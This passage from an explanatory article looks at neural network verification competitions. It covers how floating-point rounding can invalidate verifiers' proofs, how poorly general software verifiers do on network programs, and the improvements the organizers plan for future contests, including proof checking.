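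The second is rounding in the network itself. A correct proof about the real-valued network may not hold for the program a user runs. Different software libraries and processors can add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounded result, and the standard file format for networks, ONNX, doesn't specify the order. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of neural network verifiers' proofs. A user can guard against them by requiring a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error.

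Verifying the program code directly would account for the rounding, but current tools are not ready for it. The same study ran eight general software verifiers on 912 programs containing networks or parts of networks. On average, they gave a correct answer on 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 percent.

Among the six leading VNN-COMP tools, only PyRAT's developers mention floating-point soundness in their tool description, and they claim it only for CPU computations. In 2026, PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, so the guarantee may not cover all of its proofs.

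### What the organizers still want to improve

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new counterexample rule doesn't settle every borderline case, because their reference program also rounds. Fixing its version makes the verdicts reproducible, but another program could still give a different verdict. They also list other improvements for future competitions:

- using the known answers as the ground truth on benchmarks that have them, instead of relying on tools to contradict one another;
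- adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year, which the current scores can't do because each is relative to that year's best tool;
- reducing the amount of tuning that teams do for the competition;
- letting tools process instances in batches;
- testing soundness more rigorously.

All but the first were already on the list that Brix and colleagues published in 2024. The long-term goal is to require each tool to produce a proof with every claim that a property holds. A separate program could then check the proof, so a false claim would no longer go unnoticed when no other tool finds a counterexample.
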